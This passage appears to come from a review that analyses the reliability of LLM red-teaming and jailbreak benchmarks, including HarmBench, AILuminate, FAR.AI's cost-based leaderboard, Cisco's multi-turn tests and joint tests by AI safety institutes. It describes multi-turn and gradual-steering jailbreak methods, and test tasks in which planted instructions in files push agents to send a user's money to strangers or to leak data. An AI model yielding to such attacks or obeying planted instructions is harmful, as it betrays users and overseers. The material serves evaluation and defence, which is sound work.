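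The significance tests probably also overstate the certainty. The 20,812 results come from only 45 sets of instructions, or about 460 results per set, and all five targets received the same starting prompts. The statistical model accounts for differences between templates, harms and targets, but not between individual sets or prompts. If results within a set had a correlation of just 0.01, the full sample would give only as much information as about 3,700 independent results. With that many results, the effect of length would still be clear, but the effect of breadth would be doubtful.

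A single judge also scored everything, so any tendency to misjudge certain styles of attack could look like an effect of the instructions.

### A stronger target and a stronger attacker

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, which they don't name. They first added it as a sixth target. All four effects kept their direction in the combined data but were weaker for the new target alone. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, was no longer significant for that target. If length had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The effects of breadth and examples only just reached significance.

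Adding this target also made the choice of model more influential relative to the instructions. The typical shift between targets rose from 1.31 times the odds to about 5.7 times, because the commercial model was much harder to attack than the other five. Instructions and targets had therefore had nearly equal influence only because the models tested had similar defences. Such tests are common, though, and a small difference in method is most likely to change a ranking when defences are similar.

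Next, the researchers used a version of the commercial model to rewrite the templates and write the attacks. Success rates rose, and both breadth and length remained significant, although short and long instructions now did about equally well. Examples and definitions were no longer significant at first, but became so again when the researchers removed the term for other differences between templates. They correctly argue that this term overlaps too much with the two properties, but removing it means assuming that the templates don't differ in any other relevant way. Using a stronger attacker with the same five templates can't establish whether examples and definitions have an effect of their own.

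The unexplained differences between templates were larger with the stronger attacker. They typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.58, compared with 1.16 for the weaker attacker. If this holds more generally, sharing the exact instructions will matter more as automated attackers improve.

### People and automated attackers

All five templates were meant for people, but only models followed them in the experiment, and simulated attackers are an uncertain guide to how people would react to new instructions. A model may imitate an example, while a person may get bored and try something else. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss strange but effective inputs that automated search finds. Some strategies that people discovered, such as spreading an attack over several messages, don't emerge from automated methods on their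 own.

Most direct comparisons of manual and automated attacks are uncontrolled. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by their employer, Dreadnode. Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. But users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack script may be more skilled to begin with.

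The way the researchers identified automation adds to the problem, because they initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, before classifying the rest in other ways. Only about 2% of individual requests succeeded. If every request had that chance independently, ten requests would solve a challenge 18% of the time and a hundred would solve it 86% of the time. Automated sessions may therefore have done better largely because they made more attempts. Mulla and colleagues also found that people who succeeded by hand were often much faster on problems that required creative reasoning.

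Effort was unequal in the other direction in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports a competition with over 500 participants, who as a group succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a better-controlled comparison, in which the same framework ran with different libraries of attack methods. Software carried out all the attacks, so the experiment compares only who invented the methods. The success rate was 0.75 for methods invented by people and 0.78 for methods proposed by a model. For both libraries together, the paper's table gives 0.82 but its text gives 0.86. This discrepancy is larger than the difference between the human and model methods, so the experiment doesn't show which source is better.

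There is even less evidence on how human testers' backgrounds affect results. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tested chatbots for stereotypes about a group to which they belonged. Of their 82 attacks, 52 succeeded (63%), 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Counting the ambiguous cases as successes raises the rate to 80%. No outsiders did the same task for comparison, so the study cannot show how much the testers' own experience contributed.

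### Taking an attack apart

Some experiments change the attack method. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided five attacks that work through conversation into interchangeable modules. One module sets the overall strategy, another writes each message, and a third rewrites messages that fail. A flow controller determines whether to continue, retry or start again, and a judge evaluates the replies. They tested the attacks with 159 harmful requests on four target models.

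The first experiments measured how the conditions around the attacks affected success rates. A tighter limit on messages and retries changed the rates by +5.0 to −35.9 points, and requiring three judges to agree lowered them by 5.1 to 69.2 points. A tighter limit shouldn't help an attacker, so the 5-point rise is probably due to chance and gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary between runs.

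Testing the methods under equal conditions also changed their ranking. On GPT-4o, a method that gradually steers the conversation ranked fourth of five, at 74.2%, under the original conditions. With equal budgets and all three judges, it came first at 67.3%, while the previous leader fell from 92.5% to 44.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped modules in the gradual method for those of the other attacks. The module that writes the messages made the most difference, while rewriting and flow control had moderate effects. Because the researchers kept the best version at each stage before testing the next, the measured effect of a module may depend on the order in which they tested them. They also started from only one method.

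They also combined the gradual method's message writer with another attack's rewriting and flow control. The combination beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 target models, so the findings about individual modules helped predict which attack would be stronger. However, the borrowed flow control adjusts the attack according to a judge's scores, while the gradual method's own flow control responds to refusals. Part of the improvement over the gradual method may therefore come from attacks that score higher without being more harmful.

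In the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, the attacking model writes each message in response to the target's previous reply, so a second team can't reproduce the attacks from a fixed list of prompts. Even with the same attacking model and settings, the team can only hope to match the overall rate.

### One message or several

Multi-turn attacks often succeed more than single messages do. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% with five. But each turn is also another chance to succeed. If five independent tries each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, so retrying alone could account for the whole gain if the goals are about equally hard.

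*MultiBreak* compares single messages with multi-turn conversations on the same harmful intents and finds that the gap grows with the number of turns. But the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful attack took, so these conversations had presumably already worked on some model. The single messages came from an automated method, and nothing suggests they had passed a similar test. The comparison therefore changes both the length of the attacks and how the researchers obtained them.

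*M2S* (2025) compresses existing multi-turn attacks into single messages. On many models, the compressed versions worked as well as the original conversations or better. This suggests that much of the effectiveness of multi-turn attacks comes from what the attacker writes and the chance to retry. To isolate the effect of using multiple turns, a red team would have to keep the content and the number of tries the same.

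### The target's system prompt

For the kitchen shop, the most relevant target setting is its system prompt, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models. They switched three elements on and off: a system prompt asking for safe behaviour, a line telling the model how to begin its answer, and the attack method. Even small changes to the prompt could produce statistically significant shifts in the results, meaning shifts that were unlikely to be chance but not necessarily large. The models, which include Llama 2 and Vicuna, are also small and several generations old.

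*Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on GPT-5-Chat, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, both with the usual system prompt and with none. When an attack nearly always works, a system prompt can't raise its success rate much, so this result may not apply to weaker attacks.

### Which parts change the result most

The table ranks the parts of the test by the largest change, in percentage points, measured in a reasonably controlled experiment. The message writer has no single comparable figure, so its position is approximate.

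| Part | Largest measured change | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 69 points | requiring agreement can only lower the rate | Zhang and colleagues |
| Attacker's budget | 36 points | several limits changed together | Zhang and colleagues |
| Message writer | larger than other attack modules | one starting method | Zhang and colleagues |
| Examples in instructions | 7 points | only five templates | Feffer and colleagues |
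| Length of instructions | 4 points | partly depends on the template | Feffer and colleagues |
| Definitions of harm | 4 points | only five templates | Feffer and colleagues |
| Breadth of named risk | 2 points | the harm changed too | Feffer and colleagues |

The order of these effects is more reliable than the gaps between them. The entries for the judge and budget are the most extreme of 20 combinations of attack and target, while those for instructions are averages over all targets. Success rates in the instruction experiment were also low, which left less room for change in percentage points. However, examples raised the odds of success by a factor of only about 1.65, while the 36-point drop from a tighter budget cut the odds by a factor of 4.7. Teams that can standardise only a few things should therefore begin with the judge and the budget, then share the attack software and its instructions.

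It is unclear where the number of turns, the system prompt and the choice between people and software belong in this ranking. Their measured effects range from almost nothing to 51 points, but the largest effects come from comparisons that also changed the number of attempts.

Other parts of the test appear never to have been studied in a controlled experiment. Feffer and colleagues left eight of their 13 dimensions untested, including expertise, pay, rules of conduct and the time available. No known comparison has had testers from different backgrounds attack the same system under the same conditions. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned human testers to different instructions either, even though all five templates were intended for people to read.

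## One test applied to many systems

The simplest way to keep the judge, the budget and the instructions the same is to run one test on every system. In a public benchmark, one organisation chooses the attack goals, the attacks, the judge and the aggregation rule and applies them to many models, so that ideally only the model changes. The kitchen shop could use the published scores to choose a model for its assistant, but it would find several benchmarks that report different measures, such as a success rate or a price in dollars.

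### HarmBench

By early 2024, researchers had published many automated attacks but had rarely compared them on the same test. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation setups in ten earlier papers. They also found that the setups differed in how many tokens the target may write before the software cuts it off, a limit that had not been standardised. With judges that search for fixed phrases, changing this limit alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. If the cut-off comes early, for example, a response that opens cooperatively and then refuses can count as a success.

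HarmBench limits responses to 512 tokens for every target model. It supplies 510 attack goals, 110 of which include an image. Researchers may use 100 of the goals to develop an attack or a defence and must keep the other 410 for the final test. To choose a judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, Mazeika and colleagues tested candidates on three kinds of awkward response: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text about something else. Many of the judges used in earlier papers did badly on these.

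HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every target, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones. Earlier papers were hard to compare on this scale because their tests barely overlapped.

HarmBench also has the target choose the most probable token at each step, so the same input should always produce the same response. This reduces the computation needed and makes the test easier to repeat, but real users usually get responses with some randomness, and an attacker can exploit that by retrying. A low HarmBench score therefore doesn't show how well a model would resist an attacker who sends the same request 50 times.

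### A safety score with and without attacks

MLCommons measures how much worse a model behaves under attack than it does normally. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the draft version of its Jailbreak Benchmark, numbered 0.5. For models that take only text, the procedure is as follows:

1. The testers send the model 1,200 plain requests from a public set covering the 12 AILuminate hazards.
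2. A judge reads each response together with the request and labels it violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating responses is the safety score.
3. Software rewrites every request with every attack tactic in the benchmark, and the testers send the rewritten versions to the same model.
4. The same judge reads each new response together with the original request. The share of non-violating responses is now the jailbreak score.
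5. The testers subtract the jailbreak score from the safety score. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also converts both scores into grades, mostly by comparison with an open-weight reference model. The thresholds imply that the reference model gave violating responses to about 15.4% of the plain requests. A model is graded "Good" if its rate is 0.5 to 1.5 times that (7.7% to 23.1%) and "Poor" if its rate is 46.3% or higher. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, 0.1%, and no model reached it.

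All 39 text models scored lower under attack than without it. The average score fell 19.8 percentage points, from 79.9% to 60.1%. Thirty-five models lost at least one grade, and six of them lost two. Among five models that also take images, the average drop was 25.3 points, although one did slightly better under attack.

The gap alone is not enough to rank models. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 80%, but it is much less safe in both conditions. MLCommons reports both scores as well as the difference.

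The size of the gap also depends on which tactics are in the benchmark. All but one of them cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, and all but one made at least one other model safer. Every tactic has equal weight, so adding weak tactics shrinks the average gap, even though a real attacker would drop them. Goel and colleagues accept that the results depend critically on the choice of tactics and say the tactics should represent how people attack systems in practice.

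### The same judge, but different errors

The original AILuminate safety benchmark used a panel of judges, but the jailbreak draft uses a single language model with special instructions, partly because some panel members couldn't process the longer attack prompts. Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on labelled examples that they had rewritten with the benchmark's attacks. The one they chose missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of non-violating ones. Another candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3% but missed 84.8%.

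The test uses the same judge for both halves to make the two scores strictly comparable, but the published figures show that the judge's error rate differs between the halves. On the attack examples, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses. At that rate, it would report a violating share of at least 29.7% even for a perfectly safe model, yet the average share without attacks was 20.1%. The judge must therefore raise far fewer false alarms on responses to plain requests.

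Some of the Resilience Gap may then come from the judge. Under attack, the average violating share was 39.9%. Correcting this for the published error rates gives (0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297), or about 19%, which is almost the same as the uncorrected share without attacks. Taken literally, this would mean the attacks had no effect on average.

That is probably too pessimistic. The labelled examples may have been harder to judge than typical responses, and at least two models had violating shares below 23.1% under attack, which would be unlikely if the false alarm rate were 29.7% for every model. False alarms at that rate also can't explain the drops of more than 30 points on single tactics. The attacks very likely did some harm, but 19.8 points is not a reliable estimate of how much. Goel and colleagues say the judge's accuracy is too low for a finished benchmark.

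### Why the models have no names

MLCommons publishes the draft results under anonymous labels, from "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39". While a benchmark is in development, its policy is to test only models with public weights and report them anonymously. Naming the models would also have been unfair because of how the team chose them. It started from the top 100 open models on the LMSys Arena, a public ranking of language models, ran as many as it could, skipped any that failed and made no special effort to check that each one was working properly.

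MLCommons also keeps the attacks and the papers they came from secret, and describes them privately to the owners of the systems it tested. Nobody else can repeat the test or look up a particular model's results. The draft achieves its stated purpose of showing that the procedure can run on many models, but it can't help the kitchen shop choose one.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0, with named results and a more accurate judge, in the first quarter of 2026. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* came out in October. Its judges wrongly flag 37.9% of harmless responses, compared with 29.7% in the draft, so they are worse on this measure unless the new examples were harder.

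### What a reliable attack costs to find

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, measures a model's security by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on at least three quarters of the goals in a field such as chemistry or cyber security. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known components and tried them on four leading models. To save money, they tested attacks on eight goals per field first, then on 24 more, and used all 72 only for the attacks that passed these earlier rounds.

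Cost and success rate can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks reach every goal and the other 980 reach none. The average success rate is only 2%, but an attacker needs only about 50 tries to find a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that reaches every goal. If every attack instead reaches 40% of the goals, the average is 20 times higher, but there is no universal jailbreak to find at any cost. Cost is the better measure for an attacker who wants a jailbreak to reuse, and success rate is better for one who has a single request and will try anything.

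In simplified form, if a share *p* of the attacks are universal and each one costs *c* to test, then

expected cost = *c* / *p*.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker would need about 16 tries to find one for Grok and 56 for Gemini. FAR.AI estimates the costs at $58 and $278, respectively. Its own formula also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.

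None of the attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the nonprofit's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives only a lower limit of $14,200 for the cost of finding one. With no success in 1,000 tries, *p* is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would expect to need at least 333 tries. That is 21 times as many as for Grok, but the cost is at least 245 times Grok's $58. The rest of the difference must come from elsewhere in the calculation, presumably including what each provider charges for a test. If so, a provider could improve its score by raising its prices. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of estimating the cost change the dollar figures but not the ranking.

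The price also doesn't account for the attacker's skill. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 attacks from the same components, of which 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. With that person's help, an attacker would need only one or two tries to find a universal attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum that also scores ease of discovery, but from zero to three and separately from severity.

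FAR.AI says it tested the four models "under identical conditions", which is nearly true. Claude and GPT did the first round at a medium reasoning level, which probably made them slightly easier to attack, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high level. The limit on response length ranged from 8,192 tokens for Gemini to 128,000 for Claude and GPT. This difference matters less than it did for HarmBench, because fewer than 0.1% of responses may have been cut short. A more important restriction is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the target's replies.

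### Cisco's two rankings

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, using 2,006 single messages per model and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations across all the models. Cisco sells AI security products, so the report's conclusion that buyers should commission more thorough tests suits its commercial interests. The table lists the nine models for which the report's text includes enough figures to compare rates for the two kinds of test.

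| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
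| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The differences at the bottom of the table are the most informative because extra turns can't hurt an attacker, who can always stop after one message. If Amazon's Nova models resist conversations much better than single messages, the two tests must differ in more than the number of turns. Cisco drew the single messages and the conversations from different material and deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed. The study therefore shows that two tests from one company can rank models differently, but not how much the extra turns help an attacker.

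The multi-turn rate is also a share of attacks, and each conversation contains nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeds at least once is probably higher. Attacks within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the real margins of error are wider than the published ones, and small differences such as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 mean little. Conley and Chang give no error rates for the judge.

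Academic work supports the general finding that models are more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang cite a 2025 workshop paper by Singhania and colleagues, who found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. They also cite another group's finding that single-turn results don't reliably predict how models cope with repeated pressure. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) mentions an earlier Cisco study that found multi-turn rates two to ten times higher on eight open models, but this isn't independent evidence because Cisco ran both studies. None of this work confirms the size of the differences in the table or the odd results for Nova.

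### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the nine models in the table, the correlation between Cisco's two rankings is 0.40. Without the three Nova models it is 0.89, so most of the disagreement comes from one company's models.

Timm and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of their random and expert-built attacks across ten combinations (two models, each tested in five fields). The agreement is strong but not very surprising, since both sets of attacks use the same components, goals and judge.

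Agreement between organisations is harder to check, because MLCommons' draft does not name the models it tested, and Cisco and FAR.AI tested no model version in common. Both did test models from the same four companies, and both found those from Anthropic and OpenAI harder to attack than those from Google and xAI. Cisco found this with both single messages and conversations. Two random rankings of four companies would agree on the top pair one time in six, so this is only mild evidence that the tests measure the same thing. The order of Google and xAI is less consistent. FAR.AI found Grok easier to break than Gemini, but in Cisco's conversations Gemini resisted attacks better than Grok without reasoning and worse than Grok with reasoning.

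Grok's reasoning setting also shows that a model's name isn't enough to identify the target. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn success rate by 44.83 points, more than the difference between most pairs of models in the study. Two teams could both test "Grok 4.1 Fast" and get very different results solely because one had reasoning on and the other had it off.

A third organisation's results partly fit the pattern. TELUS Digital (2026), which sells AI testing, ran more than 620,000 attacks on 34 models and found success rates from 1.3% to 93%. Five of the ten models with rates below 5% were Claude models, including the one with the lowest rate. Results on model size differed across the three benchmarks. TELUS Digital found that smaller models were the most vulnerable. In Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded about half as often against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 as against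 the full model. HarmBench found no relation between size and robustness.

Even good agreement wouldn't prove that the tests are valid. Conley and Chang cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow general ability. Two benchmarks could agree because both partly measure how capable a model is. The link was much weaker for attacks that adapt to the model than for attacks with fixed texts, which is another reason to include adaptive attacks in a shared test.

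### How a published test ages

A benchmark also becomes easier with time. Later models may have trained on its prompts, and providers block attack texts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they mostly wrote new versions of known techniques. Such training or blocking lowers the success rate, although a slightly different attack might work as well as before. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2026) argues that publication itself often spoils AI security benchmarks and that nobody should treat their scores as security ratings.

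Goals and attack texts can become outdated at different speeds. HarmBench's goals are public, including the 410 that developers aren't supposed to train on, and keeping those out of training depends entirely on trust. Many of its attack methods generate new texts for each target, so those texts become outdated more slowly. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), researchers also use HarmBench to develop defences, which makes it especially important that they don't train on the 410 reserved goals.

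MLCommons' draft has the opposite arrangement, with public requests and secret attacks. This could distort the Resilience Gap. If a developer trains a model on the public requests, the model's safety score without attacks will rise, but its score under attack may rise less. The gap would widen even though the model was slightly safer. Goel and colleagues planned to use hidden requests in version 1.0, which would reduce this problem.

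Another option is to keep part of the test private. Scale AI's *Fortress* has 1,010 hostile prompts, of which 500 are public. It also pairs every hostile prompt with a harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless version. The harmless prompts help catch models that were simply trained to refuse anything resembling the published test.

Hidden prompts don't stay hidden indefinitely, because the evaluator has to send them to a commercial model to test it, and the provider can keep them. Responsible disclosure also makes old attacks less useful for measurement. FAR.AI sent the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks so that they could fix the weaknesses. If they do, users will benefit, but the same attacks will have a lower success rate in later tests.

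Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in the "political activities" prompts. Goel and colleagues call it crucial that tactics resemble real attacks, but no outsider can check whether MLCommons' tactics do. Publishing results helps less than publishing prompts. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also sells private tests to AI developers, releases the results of its 17-benchmark Frontier Hazard Tracker under an open licence. Readers can use such data to check a ranking, but they need the prompts to check whether the tests behind it are valid.

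The alternative to secrecy is to renew the test regularly, as FAR.AI intends to do. Scores from different editions are then not directly comparable, but a reference model could connect them if its weights are public and the testers rerun it on each edition. Suppose the reference model gives violating responses to 20% of the prompts in the first edition and 40% in a harder second one. A model that scored 10% on the first and another that scores 20% on the second would get the same grade, because each has half the reference rate. This works only if the new attacks affect all models about equally, which MLCommons' results make doubtful. The testers also have to keep the same reference model, but MLCommons chose a new one for the jailbreak draft.

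Evaluators could get much of the benefit of both approaches by publishing each set of prompts, with the judge's verdicts, once they have replaced it. Developers would gain little from training on a retired set. Outsiders couldn't find any faults until the set had been replaced, but they could still correct the old scores and would know what to look for in the new ones.

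## Several teams testing the same systems

With a public benchmark, one organisation tests many models, which doesn't show whether another organisation would get the same results. Finding that out requires several teams to test the same model, and few have done so publicly. Most of the published cases come from a group of government institutes formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group's best-practice document does not cover red teaming.

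Some of the joint tests have no attacker but are still useful evidence because fewer parts can differ between teams. If institutes can't agree on how often a model solves school maths problems, they are unlikely to agree on an attack success rate.

### A gap on school maths

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with definite answers. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points.

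The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes for the difference in their scores. Their software extracted the final answer differently, and they had set different limits on response length. After the fix, the Singapore team's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US team's 96.4%. If the Singapore team had worked alone, it would probably have reported the lower figure, and readers would have blamed the model for errors in the testing software. A red-team test can go wrong in this way at two points, because software has to process both the target's response and the judge's verdict.

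The UK's score was 94.8%, so a gap of 1.6 points remained. If the published margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points are standard errors, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference and may not be due to chance. The UK team apparently used different worked examples, which could explain the gap.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for a second benchmark, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7% with the US team's prompt, compared with 77.5% for Singapore and 73.3% for the UK, which both used basic instructions. All three scores are valid, but they measure what the model does with different amounts of help.

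Hersey (2024) reports in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the US and UK institutes also jointly tested an Anthropic model that year. However, a joint test can't show whether the two teams would have reached the same result separately.

### The same tasks in two pipelines

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of reproducibility, a joint study by the Singapore and Korea institutes. Each institute wrote six office and customer-service tasks, and both ran all twelve. Some of the tasks would suit the kitchen shop. In one, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's prices, which the agent must not reveal. In another, the agent must handle a refund without telling the customer about an internal risk flag. The tasks include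 no jailbreaks, so the study measures careless leaks instead of successful attacks.

The institutes shared the tasks, the scoring criteria, three agent models and a fourth model that acted as both the judge and the simulated user. Each institute then built its own pipeline, the software that runs the test, and ran every task ten times with each agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

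| Tasks written by | Agent | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude from the variation that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built pipelines. That seems too pessimistic for five of the six rows, where the gap is less than 5 points. With about 60 runs on each side and rates near 20%, the difference would have a standard deviation of up to 7 points from chance alone.

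Part of the remaining gap on Korea's tasks exists because the study excludes runs that hit the step limit before the agent finished. Singapore's pipeline had 17 such runs. If they counted as failures, Singapore's rates for the three agents would be 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within 2 percentage points of Korea's.

Model B on Singapore's tasks is the exception, with a 23-point gap between the institutes that is too large to dismiss as chance. The gap comes entirely from how often the model completed the tasks correctly. Model B met every safety criterion in all 60 runs in Singapore's pipeline and in 59 of 60 in Korea's, so both institutes found that it rarely leaks data on these tasks.

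Singapore's and Korea's pipelines also disagree about how Model B compares with the other agents, but only under one of two scoring methods. Model B had the highest share of fully correct runs in Singapore's pipeline and the lowest in Korea's, but it met the highest share of individual correctness criteria in both.

Similar totals can also hide differences. Model C's results on Korea's tasks are less than a point apart in the Korean and Singaporean pipelines, but the judge marked 19.1% of the safety criteria as not applicable in Korea's pipeline, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. A criterion is not applicable if the agent never took the step that could have caused a leak, such as sending an email that could have included a password. Korea's runs therefore tested Model C's safety less thoroughly.

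The study's results don't show which part of the pipelines caused these differences, because several parts varied at once. Singapore mostly used simulated tools, while Korea used some live ones. In Korea's version the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and user took turns. The limits on run length also differed. The institutes wanted to see the same problem under different conditions, so they treated this variation in setup as part of the design.

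The simulated user could also change a test. In one flight-booking run, the agent said it couldn't find the reservation, and the model playing the customer invented a confirmation number and flight times. Giving that model more background information mostly solved the problem.

Judge errors may also have contributed. People checked a 10% sample of the runs and disagreed with the judge on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 18 of 408 in Korea's. A run has to meet every criterion to count as a success, so one wrong verdict can change the result. In Singapore's sample, the people and the judge agreed on 99.3% of the criteria but only 91.7% of the runs.

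### Many languages and many annotators

In two other exercises, the network studied how safety results change with language. The first used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and several existing benchmarks, including AILuminate, according to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute. The Frontier Model Forum says participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judges disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), came out in June, and the exercise on agents followed in July.

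*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise, half of which was close to red teaming. Testers gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly.

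Singapore ran all the main tests with its own software, Moonshot. The other institutes translated the tasks and tools and labelled the results in their languages. This kept the testing software constant, but each language had its own translation and annotators, so the exercise can't separate their effects from the effect of the language.

The larger agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Neither range measures only how well safeguards work across languages. In Farsi, for example, the translated tools often failed. The smaller agent did better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information, but the Canadian team that studied these results suspects that it was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, in which case its safety score would fall as its Farsi improved.

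Annotators also labeled differently. In doubtful cases, some tended to choose pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". People who read the same transcript sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had done harm. Some tasks were also ambiguous. For instance, it was unclear whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English labels, but this does not help with the other eight languages.

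Even the English baseline varies slightly within the report. The Canadian team puts the larger agent's pass rate in English at 57.1%, or 89 of 156 tasks, while the French team puts it at 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference. The French team may have left out tasks that were impossible to assess, since 89 of 148 is also 60%.

The two automated judges disagreed with the human labels more often than the judge in the later Singapore–Korea study. One disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%, compared with 8.3% of whole runs in Singapore's 2026 sample. The studies used different tasks and judges, but the scoring instructions probably account for some of the improvement. In 2025, the judges had to decide whether a task was malicious and then choose a general description of what the agent had done. In 2026, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no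 questions for each task, keeping them as factual as possible. For example, they would ask whether an email contained an API key rather than whether it contained sensitive information.

The other half of the 2025 exercise tested hacking skills. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, and each then varied different settings. The choice of puzzle set had by far the largest effect on the success rate. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, partly because the agents found other ways to run the same commands. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also made almost no difference.

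The main analysis pools the institutes' runs, so it doesn't show whether their baselines agreed, but it does show why a second team should repeat each attempt. On Intercode, one model had both successful and failed attempts on 57% of the puzzles, and the other did on 49%.

The report also contradicts itself about temperature, even though the institutes shared their methods and wrote it together. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected, but the summary of findings gives the opposite result. The charts and several passages support the detailed analysis. A team that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model's settings.

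### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

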